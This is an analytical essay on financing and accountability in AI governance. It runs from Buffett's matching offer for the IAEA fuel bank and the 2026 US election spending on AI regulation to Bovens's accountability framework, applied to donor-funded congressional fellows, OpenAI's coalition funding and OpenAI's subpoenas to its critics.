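Raising the money took two and a half years, and opening the bank took 13 years. Neither condition had been met by Buffett's original deadline, so he extended it by a year three times. NTI had to show him progress before each extension, which kept some pressure on everyone.

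### Why states paid

A condition like Buffett's makes a government's contribution worth more to that government. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country would gain $12 million from having the full $150 million bank and is asked for $10 million. If its money only made the bank slightly bigger, the country would gain about $0.8 million in return. If its money were the last $10 million needed to open the bank, the country would gain the full $12 million and end up $2 million ahead.

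Kuwait was close to that position. By NTI's figures, the other governments had pledged $97 million, so Kuwait's pledge supplied the last $3 million required from states. Buffett's $50 million then depended only on the IAEA board's approval. But the condition does not eliminate free riding, because Kuwait would have been even better off if somebody else had paid, and countries that gave nothing can use the bank too.

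The contributors also had their own reasons. Norway's representative at the IAEA, Kåre Aas, said the decision was not difficult, because the bank would reduce the incentive to enrich uranium while helping countries that wanted nuclear power. Norway already knew NTI from earlier work on civilian uranium. The United Arab Emirates planned to buy its fuel abroad. Its ambassador, Hamad Alkaabi, hoped that support from a Middle Eastern country would ease suspicions that the plan was meant to take away other countries' nuclear rights.

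Those suspicions nearly stopped the bank after the money had arrived. In January 2010 the IAEA's staff had to assure members that they could use the bank and still enrich uranium themselves. NTI's president, Charles Curtis, and his colleague Corey Hinderstein spent months talking to undecided delegations. They were entitled to sit in the board's meeting room for the vote, but they listened from an empty office in the same building so that governments wouldn't feel an NGO was intruding.

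NTI is describing its own success here, and nobody can say how much the states would have given without the match. Laura Holgate, who worked on the offer for NTI, called the two-to-one ratio critical to Buffett, who wanted governments to show tangible support. That explains why he set the condition but doesn't show that it changed a government's mind. The vote and the pledges are on record, however, and the timing fits NTI's account.

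It is harder to tell whether the bank has slowed the spread of enrichment. The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* reports that, according to the plant that stores the fuel, no country has asked for any since the bank opened. The bank's supporters expected this, since a country that feels secure may never need the reserve, but a bank that made no difference would also get no requests. To show that the bank has worked, NTI would need a country that dropped plans for an enrichment plant because of it. The United Arab Emirates has ruled out enrichment, but as part of a wider policy of relying on the international market.

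The bank also cost less than its contributors expected. ANS's *NNSA reallocates $10 million toward peaceful uses of nuclear technology* reports that the IAEA told the United States it didn't expect to need the whole $50 million. The United States moved $10 million to other projects, including cancer treatment.

### Is there an AI equivalent?

No donor is known to have offered money for an international AI institution on condition that governments pay a larger share by a deadline. The closest arrangements pool money without that condition. Current AI has a single fund to which France, foundations and companies contribute. Britain's AI Security Institute started the Alignment Project in 2025, with £15 million for research from several governments, donors and companies.

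A donor could make a similar offer for the institution that leaders asked UN members to explore in their September 2026 call. Norway and the United Arab Emirates, which helped pay for the fuel bank, signed that call, as did Kazakhstan, which hosts the bank. The donor could afford this, since Buffett's $50 million is a seventh of what Coefficient Giving committed in August 2026. Ideally, the offer would expire when leaders are already due to meet, such as at the Geneva summit.

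But the fuel bank had three advantages that an AI institution would lack. NTI could estimate what the bank would cost, because everyone knew the rough price of enough uranium to refuel a large reactor three times. An agency with a board and inspectors already existed and could run it. And the bank offered countries a service without asking them to give anything up. A matching grant would therefore suit a centre for reporting AI incidents, or a fund that lets poorer countries have models tested, much better than an agreement to limit what labs may build. Subsidising such an agreement would not help much if the United States objects to the limits themselves.

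Thirteen years is also too long if the most serious risks are a few years away. A donor could shorten the wait by choosing an existing body to run the project and asking for a host country at the start. The IAEA did not choose Kazakhstan until 2011, five years after Nunn's speech, and took another four years to settle the terms.

### Starting without governments

Harris and Deb propose a faster method in their paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. They ask one or more philanthropists to set up an Interim International AI Institution immediately and let governments take it over later. Harris teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, and Deb was then a managing director at Omidyar Network, one of the foundations in both groups of ten.

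The argument for philanthropic funding starts with the need for governments to act together, because companies can threaten to leave any country that regulates them. But governments move more slowly than the technology, and each hesitates to restrain its own companies without knowing that others will do the same. Philanthropists can decide quickly and can afford to lose their money, so they could pay for a prototype while diplomats negotiate the permanent version.

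The institution would bring 50 to 60 experts to one place for three years. They would advise any legislature that asked for help with an AI law, test a system for licensing and registering models, and coordinate the bodies that write technical standards. They would also record what worked and what failed, for whatever replaced them. After three years or sooner, the donors could hand the institution to the UN.

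Harris and Deb cite two precedents. In 1997 the media owner Ted Turner promised $1 billion to support the UN while the United States was withholding more than $1 billion in dues. The foundation he created went on to raise hundreds of millions of dollars from other donors. The Gates Foundation gave the World Health Organization $531 million in 2018 and 2019, second only to the $893 million from the United States.

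The main objection is that nobody would have authorised the new institution to do any of this. Turner and Gates gave money to organisations that already answered to governments, and UN officials kept control of how the UN used Turner's gift. The interim institution would begin with no members or mandate, yet its early choices about licensing could become the starting point for everyone else. Harris and Deb accept much of this. They write that the institution would need a democratic mandate to succeed in the long run, that philanthropic wealth is never apolitical, and that funders' power would need checks, though they don't describe these in detail.

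NTI dealt with the same problem by making government approval a condition of the gift. That delayed it by four years, which is the kind of delay Harris and Deb want to avoid. A compromise would be to start immediately on tasks that need no mandate, such as helping a legislature that has asked for help. A global register of models would need a mandate because it affects people who never asked for a register.

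The budget may also be too small. Harris and Deb estimate that three years would cost tens of millions of dollars. With $30 million, the institution would have about $180,000 per expert per year, including premises and travel. That may be enough to give advice, but the proposed tasks also include a worldwide version of the National AI Research Resource, an American plan to give researchers computing power. A US government task force estimated in 2023 that the American version alone would need $2.6 billion over six years. Even if companies donated some of the computing power, a global version would probably need far more than the institution's whole budget.

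No donor is known to have funded Harris and Deb's proposal. The UN has since done part of what they proposed by setting up its scientific panel and holding the Global Dialogue, but neither helps legislatures draft laws on request. That help, the most practical part of the plan, would still be useful.

### Money in American elections

Donors who want the United States to change its position can also try to influence its voters. In March 2026 FLI launched an $8 million advertising campaign called "Protect What's Human" in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. FLI said it chose these states because people there were already feeling AI's economic effects, according to TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*. All five also had a US Senate election that year.

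Political committees spent much more. A super PAC is an American committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on an election if it doesn't coordinate with the candidates. Two networks built around super PACs opposed each other on AI regulation in 2026. Leading the Future wants light federal rules that would override stricter state laws, and Public First wants stronger oversight. Each network also includes a non-profit that doesn't have to name its donors, so the public can't fully trace either network's money.

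NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), a Bloomberg report from just after the November elections, gives the spending totals and results:

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Best-known backers | Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei | The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife |
| Spent | Over $63 million, by its own figures | At least $54 million |
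| Candidates for Congress it backed | 17 | 48 |
| Elected | 10 | 41, with two races not yet called |

The amounts raised are less certain. Leading the Future announced $140 million in commitments at the start. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker of federal filings, shows $80.8 million raised and $37.3 million spent on 50 races. The spending figure covers only what the network's super PACs reported spending for or against candidates, which may explain why it is lower than Bloomberg's.

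On the other side, Public First's non-profit said in June that it had raised $80 million. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that Anthropic had given nothing beyond its first $20 million. However, Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) attributed half of the $80 million to Anthropic. Neither Anthropic nor Andreessen Horowitz fits the definition of a donor, because both may profit from the rules they are paying for.

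The two networks spent most of their money in primaries, where each party chooses its candidates. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept that found the networks spent $50.7 million on primaries. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

Their most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and ran for the Democratic nomination in a Manhattan district. Public First spent $15 million to help him and Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him. He lost in June. Public First had two successes in November, when Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had both written AI laws for their states, won seats in Congress.

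### Has anyone measured an effect?

The networks' success rates are weak evidence of their influence. Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of the time and Public First's 59%, but Leading the Future backed many people in safe seats who would probably have won anyway. Leading the Future also won one of the two largest contests and lost the other. It beat Bores although Public First outspent it by almost two to one. Its network then spent between $4 million and $5 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points.

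Winning candidates don't always do what their backers want, either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida, but he endorsed state AI rules that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, another of its main beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails.

Public opinion may have mattered more than either network. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), Bores called an alliance with the worst parts of the AI industry "kryptonite for a campaign". He is not a neutral source, but both networks did largely withdraw from the general election. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology industry group, had told Fortune (2026) in June that it was too early to call any of the strategies a complete success or failure.

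The spending against Bores led two donors to withdraw further support from Leading the Future. Brockman cancelled a second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, and the investor Ron Conway, its only named Democratic funder, said he would not give again. Campaigners who want to weaken an industry's political fund may do better by talking to its donors' employees than by trying to match its advertising.

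No known published study has isolated the effect of AI spending on these elections, but research on other campaigns gives some guidance. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, 2018) reviewed 49 field experiments. Its best estimate was that contact from campaigns and advertising had no effect on whom Americans chose in general elections. It found more room for persuasion in primaries, where voters can't simply follow their party. The AI networks were therefore probably right to concentrate on primaries, although the review can't show that their advertisements worked.

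FLI's campaign has no published evaluation either. If voters in its five states become more worried about AI, the advertisements may not be the reason, because FLI chose places where AI was already affecting jobs. FLI could have tested the advertisements' effect by showing them in a random half of a group of similar towns and surveying residents of all the towns before and after. That would have cost a small part of the $8 million. It would still have measured only opinions, and voters' support for tougher rules may not lead the federal government to join an international agreement.

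Large research grants are no easier to judge. Coefficient Giving says the dollar amounts are a proxy for how many promising opportunities it finds, and that its real goal is progress on the problems. Buffett's offer is easier to evaluate, at least in part, because he stated in advance what governments had to do and by when.

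## To whom NGOs, experts and donors answer

Voters can remove a minister who handles AI badly, but not an NGO director, a scientist who advises governments or a billionaire who funds the work of both. When such people persuade a government to change course, critics reasonably ask who could have stopped them.

### What accountability means

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which may be a minister, a court or a parliament, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

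A press release does not meet this definition, because the organisation can stop issuing them whenever it likes and no particular person has to judge them. A public meeting with questions comes closer, but only if the audience can do something about a bad answer. The consequences needn't be legal. Bovens avoids the word "sanction" because ombudsmen in many countries can't punish anyone but can still be very effective at getting people redress. The forum doesn't have to use its power, as long as it could.

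The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I of England required landholders to give a count of their possessions. Today citizens usually demand accounts from rulers. Bovens adds that languages such as French, German and Japanese have no exact equivalent and don't separate accountability from responsibility. Governments that promise accountability in an international text may therefore disagree about what they have promised.

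In a later article, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. People who praise an NGO as accountable often mean that its staff are open and fair, which is the virtue. Without the mechanism, outsiders cannot hold the staff to that standard.

Three other qualities are easy to confuse with accountability:

- **Transparency** means that outsiders can see what an organisation does. A forum needs that information, but an organisation can publish everything without answering to any forum.
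- **Legitimacy** means that people have good reason to accept an organisation's role. A court can have it without anyone electing the judges.
- **Representativeness** means that an organisation resembles a group or has its permission to speak for it. A random sample of voters is representative, but nobody can hold the people in it to account for their opinions.

Claims to represent others need checking. Data Privacy Brasil's *Global AI governance* reports that more than 40 civil society organisations signed a letter before the 2025 Paris summit asking for a larger role. The published list names 43 people, about a dozen of them academics, and two organisations appear twice. The signatories asked for open selection of expert groups, a duty on policymakers to respond to civil society's contributions, and funding. The duty to respond would provide part of accountability by making policymakers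 explain themselves to NGOs, but none of the three requests dealt with what NGOs owe anyone else.

### Open books and a single funder

The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, which tried to recruit states for an AI treaty, is unusually open. It has published its income, its monthly costs and targets it later missed. It got $60,000 of its first $70,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

Suppose a diplomat in Geneva reads the coalition's reports and thinks its new strategy of courting President Trump's circle is a mistake. She can write to the coalition, but it can ignore her. If the fund objects, however, the coalition may have to close. The fund is the only outsider known to have this power, and nothing suggests it has ever used it.

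NGOs do answer to tax authorities and charity regulators, which check that they spend money lawfully, and to their boards, which can dismiss a director. But a regulator won't usually ask whether an NGO gave a small foreign ministry bad advice, and many boards choose their own successors. Unions are an exception, since their leaders generally have to win elections among members. The union federations that protested about the Bletchley summit could therefore claim to answer to their members, which most think tanks can't.

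Independent experts answer mainly to other experts, who can reject their papers or stop trusting them. This check works fairly well for scientific claims, but journals don't review the public statements scientists sign, such as a call to ban superintelligence. Members of the UN's scientific panel also depend on the General Assembly for reappointment.

The chain of accountability ends with donors. An NGO that thinks its donor is making a mistake can say so, but it risks its next grant, and it can't withhold anything the donor needs. The law imposes a little more accountability on some donors. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets each year. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, the OpenAI Foundation doesn't have to, because it isn't legally a private foundation.

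### The charge of unelected influence

Critics of AI safety organisations make an argument that can be set out in four steps:

1. These organisations shape public decisions.
2. Nobody elected them.
3. A few donors keep them going.
4. So a few donors shape public decisions.

An outside body can have a large effect on a decision that somebody else takes, as METR did when its idea of scaling policies reached a summit text and later a Californian law. The usual reply to the opening claim is that states still decide. Twenty governments did choose to support the leaders' call of September 2026, and no record shows that an NGO was behind it. But NGOs undermine this reply when they tell supporters how many lawmakers they have won over, because they can't claim influence to raise money and then deny it when someone asks who elected them.

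Nobody elected the NGOs, experts and donors. Their best defense is that they don't claim their expertise gives them a mandate. Lawyers who comment on a bill aren't elected either, and a legislator who takes bad advice can lose the next election. This defense works as long as elected officials understand the advice well enough to reject it, which may not be the case in a small foreign ministry. It also fails if an unelected body starts making decisions that bind others, for example by licensing AI models.

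Defenders say that the funding comes from many sources. This is a reasonable argument about work on rights and jobs, because several large foundations pay for it and unions have their members' dues. The argument is weak for work on catastrophic risk, since Coefficient Giving provides so much of the money.

Campaigners also point out that industry spends more. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, put federal lobbying by Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft at nearly $69 million in 2022. That is about 26 times what the Horizon Institute for Public Service, the best-known programme for placing AI specialists in the US government, spent in its first year as an independent non-profit. The comparison is rough, because the companies lobby on many subjects besides AI. It also doesn't hold everywhere, as the election spending of 2026 showed. Even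 if companies have too much influence, that doesn't make donors more accountable for theirs. The campaigners' point works better as a warning that, if donors withdrew, companies would be almost the only ones able to pay for experts in Washington.

Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion also requires that donors affect what the organisations do. Donors may be paying people who would have held the same views anyway. Even then, a donor can influence a debate without giving any instructions, by choosing which groups to fund. Suppose ten equally able groups apply for money, and five want a pause in AI development while five want faster adoption. If the donor funds only the groups that want a pause, ministers will hear from five sincere organisations that all agree.

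A few donors have a large influence on which arguments about catastrophic risk reach governments, and how often, but much less on what governments then do. Coefficient Giving was on course to commit over $1 billion in 2026, but President Trump rejected international governance of AI at the UN that same year.

### Four hard cases

Bovens's definition gives a different answer in each of four disputed cases:

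| Case | Actor | Forum | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor-funded fellows in Congress | The fellow | The host office | The office ends the placement or offers no job afterwards |
| Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition | The coalition | OpenAI, and member groups once they know who pays | OpenAI stops paying, or members leave |
| A safety NGO whose donor holds shares in a lab | The NGO | The donor | No further grants for the NGO; none for the donor over the shares |
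| OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics | The non-profits | The court, at OpenAI's request | Penalties for defying a court order |

**Fellows in Congress.** In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators leading an inquiry into AI regulation with Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, each had such a fellow, according to Lazzaro. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Lazzaro noted that a 1970 law allows non-profits to pay such salaries. Many of Politico's sources still called the arrangement a conflict of interest, and critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrain companies sooner.

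The Horizon Institute ran the fellowship. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered the criticism in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said Horizon took no policy positions, let fellows and their hosts decide what to work on, and refused money from donors who seemed to want specific policy outcomes. The funding rule would exclude a donor who wanted a particular bill, but not one who believes AI could cause a catastrophe and expects better-informed offices to take the danger more seriously.

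The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Senator Jim Banks, who hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether its fellow had helped with the bill. Some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI, which suggests that Horizon doesn't select people for their opinions.

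The fellows are accountable through the host office, which directs their work, and through voters, who can remove the senator. But voters can't take a fellow's funding into account if they don't know about it. Senators also have little reason to refuse help from a fellow whose base salary of $105,000 they don't have to pay. The bad publicity doesn't seem to have hurt the programme. A notice at Rutgers University invited applications from people able to start by August 2027.

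OpenAI pledged $10 million to the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition and was still its only funder in April 2026. The coalition began as a way to support a California ballot measure to protect children who use AI. Common Sense Media (2026), an American child-advocacy group, and OpenAI had announced their joint support for the measure on 9 January. OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed a similar bill the year before, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Other advocacy groups objected that the measure would shield AI companies from liability, and its sponsors put it on hold to negotiate with the legislature instead.

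In March the coalition emailed child-safety groups across the country, asking them to endorse its priorities. Several told The San Francisco Standard that they hadn't known OpenAI was involved. Futurism's *Open Secrets* described the coalition as a front group founded by lawyers working for OpenAI. One non-profit leader, whose comments Gizmodo reprinted, called the emails "pretty misleading", and at least two groups withdrew. OpenAI was paying for the entire coalition, but local television had presented the company as "joining forces" with it, as a page from the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics shows.

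OpenAI's interest in the subject was public, since the January announcement named the company in its headline. The Standard also described the priorities as vague but fairly uncontroversial, so some groups might have endorsed them anyway. But a children's charity's endorsement is valuable to OpenAI because people assume the charity made up its own mind. The groups could impose a consequence by leaving, and some did as soon as they learned who was paying. Naming the funder in the first email would have solved most of the problem.

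Jaan Tallinn, who provides most of the money the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main funder, also invested. Both men therefore fund organisations that want rules for a company in which they have had a stake.

Such an interest could push them in either direction. A strict treaty might lower the value of Anthropic's shares by slowing the company down, or raise it by keeping out new competitors. Moskovitz has reportedly since moved his shares into a non-profit vehicle. He would then no longer profit personally, but his philanthropy would still have more to give away if Anthropic did well.

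Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), whose AI Safety Index ranks Anthropic first. An outside panel sets the grades, and there is no evidence that the shares affected the ranking, but readers of the index would reasonably want to know about them.

The OpenAI Foundation has a more direct conflict of interest. It owns a large part of OpenAI and shares all but one of its board members with the company, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. If one of the independent testers it plans to support found a dangerous flaw in an OpenAI product, nearly the same people would decide how to respond and whether to renew the tester's grant.

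**OpenAI's subpoenas.** In 2025 OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who accused it of abandoning its original mission. As part of that case, it sent subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) to at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). Encode, an AI safety group, received one in August, and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, received another addressed to him personally (Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*).

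OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that Encode had sided with Musk and that OpenAI was looking for conflicts of interest or ties to competitors, The Decoder reported. Critics of the Horizon Institute ask similar questions. In a statement reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*, Calvin conceded that a request limited to Encode's funders and its contacts with Musk might have been in good faith. He objected because OpenAI also wanted his private messages about SB 53, a California bill on transparency and whistleblowers at large AI companies.

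Tyler Johnston runs The Midas Project, which had graded companies on their Seoul promises. According to Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*, Johnston said OpenAI asked his group to name every former employee and congressional office it had spoken to. He also said his group had taken no money from Musk and would gladly have told OpenAI so if it had asked.

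Requests for a campaign group's funding sources and requests for its messages deserve different answers. The public has an interest in knowing who funds the group, and the group can disclose this without harming anyone. Disclosing its messages to legislators and former employees would show a company what its critics are planning and who is helping them. OpenAI could not act as a neutral forum, because these groups exist partly to watch companies like it. The court could enforce or narrow the subpoenas, but it wasn't judging the non-profits' conduct.

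The Midas Project still suffered a consequence, although no forum had found that it did anything wrong. Johnston said that insurance brokers refused to cover the organization after news reports about the subpoena. The subpoenas were more like William I's demand for accounts from his subjects than accountability in Bovens's sense.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone. Kwon said that using a sheriff to deliver subpoenas was standard procedure and that the company had not opposed SB 53. But the breadth of the requests and the number of critics who received them suggest that it did mean to intimidate them. The subpoenas didn't silence The Midas Project, which by February 2026 was publicly accusing OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law. OpenAI replied that the group had misread its safety policy, Fortune (2026) reported. However, an organisation that decided to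 keep quiet would not have made the news. OpenAI won the case against Musk (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits*, 2026), but that doesn't show whether it needed its critics' messages.

### Remedies and their costs

**Disclosing funders** takes little more time than writing a list. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) states that Google.org, Google's charitable arm, paid for the work and that its authors have no conflicts of interest. It also names each author's employer. One of the four authors works for Armilla AI, which sells assessments and insurance for AI systems, and the paper recommends that certification and assurance become a "unifying layer" of AI governance. The recommendation may well be right, but readers have to spot the connection themselves and decide how much it matters.

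Disclosures can also name an intermediary instead of the original donor. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable among the institute's grants for 2024. Both manage donor-advised funds, accounts that let clients recommend grants, and the list does not name the clients.

**Capping any one donor's share** would give NGOs more freedom to disagree with a donor. GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, has limited any single donor to 20% of its operating costs. Under the same rule, the Baruch coalition, which had only $10,000 from other sources, could have taken just $2,500 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The total of $12,500 would have covered less than two months of its costs. A cap suits large organisations with many donors, but new ones usually start with a single backer. A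 cap also does little good if the donors all made their money at the same company.

**Recusal** means that a person with a conflict of interest stays out of the decision. Brookings' *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2025) defines conflicts broadly enough to include even the appearance of one. Open Philanthropy took a looser approach when it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. It disclosed that its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, shared a house with two OpenAI researchers and was engaged to the sister of one of them. Karnofsky still joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement.

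Jason Matheny, who heads the RAND Corporation, a large American think tank that advises on AI policy, gave up his role as a trustee overseeing Anthropic in December 2023 to avoid a possible conflict of interest. When someone steps aside, the organisation loses their knowledge, which is a serious loss in a small field. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, has argued that congressional fellows shouldn't work on policies in which their funder has an interest, according to the Washington Examiner. That rule would hardly work for AI fellows, because one whose funder is interested in AI policy generally would have nothing left to work on.

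**Firewalls** let an organization take a funder's money while keeping the funder out of its decisions. Harvard Kennedy School, for example, says no funder may interfere with its research methods or findings. Outsiders have trouble checking whether such a rule is followed. In 2023 Joan Donovan, a former disinformation researcher at the school, accused the university of ending her work to please donors linked to Meta. Harvard denied it, and the public had little way to find out who was right.

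**Elected or rotating leaders** would give an NGO someone to answer to besides its donors. Members of Amnesty International elect the boards of their national sections, and delegates from those sections elect the international board. Deciding this way is slow. Amnesty spent about two years on research and consultation before its delegates voted in 2015 to support decriminalising sex work, and an AI lab may release several generations of models in that time. People also choose whether to join, so even a fully democratic NGO answers only to those who already care about its cause. The UN's Internet Governance Forum uses rotation instead, and replaces roughly a third of its advisory group each year. This keeps the same few people from staying on indefinitely, though the UN still chooses the replacements.

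**Seats for affected communities** have a good precedent in health. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria reserves one of the 20 voting seats on its board for people who live with or are affected by the diseases. The Fund has to pay for travel, interpreters and preparation, or the seat would go to whoever could afford to attend. An AI coalition could reserve seats for workers who have lost jobs to algorithms or for children's groups. People at risk from a catastrophe are harder to represent this way, because they include everyone and many of those with the most to lose have not been born.

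**Outside evaluation of grants** could show the public what a donor's money achieved. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment written for donors, reports that every fellow who had completed the programme so far had stayed in policy or public service. Founders Pledge counts this in Horizon's favour, while the Washington Examiner treats the fellows' job offers as a way for Horizon's influence to persist. Neither shows whether the fellows made any law better or worse. An evaluator could interview staff in offices that hosted fellows and in similar offices that didn't, and compare what they had done on AI. That would take months and cost far more than counting jobs. Before starting, the evaluator would also need the donor to promise to publish the results, even if they were embarrassing.
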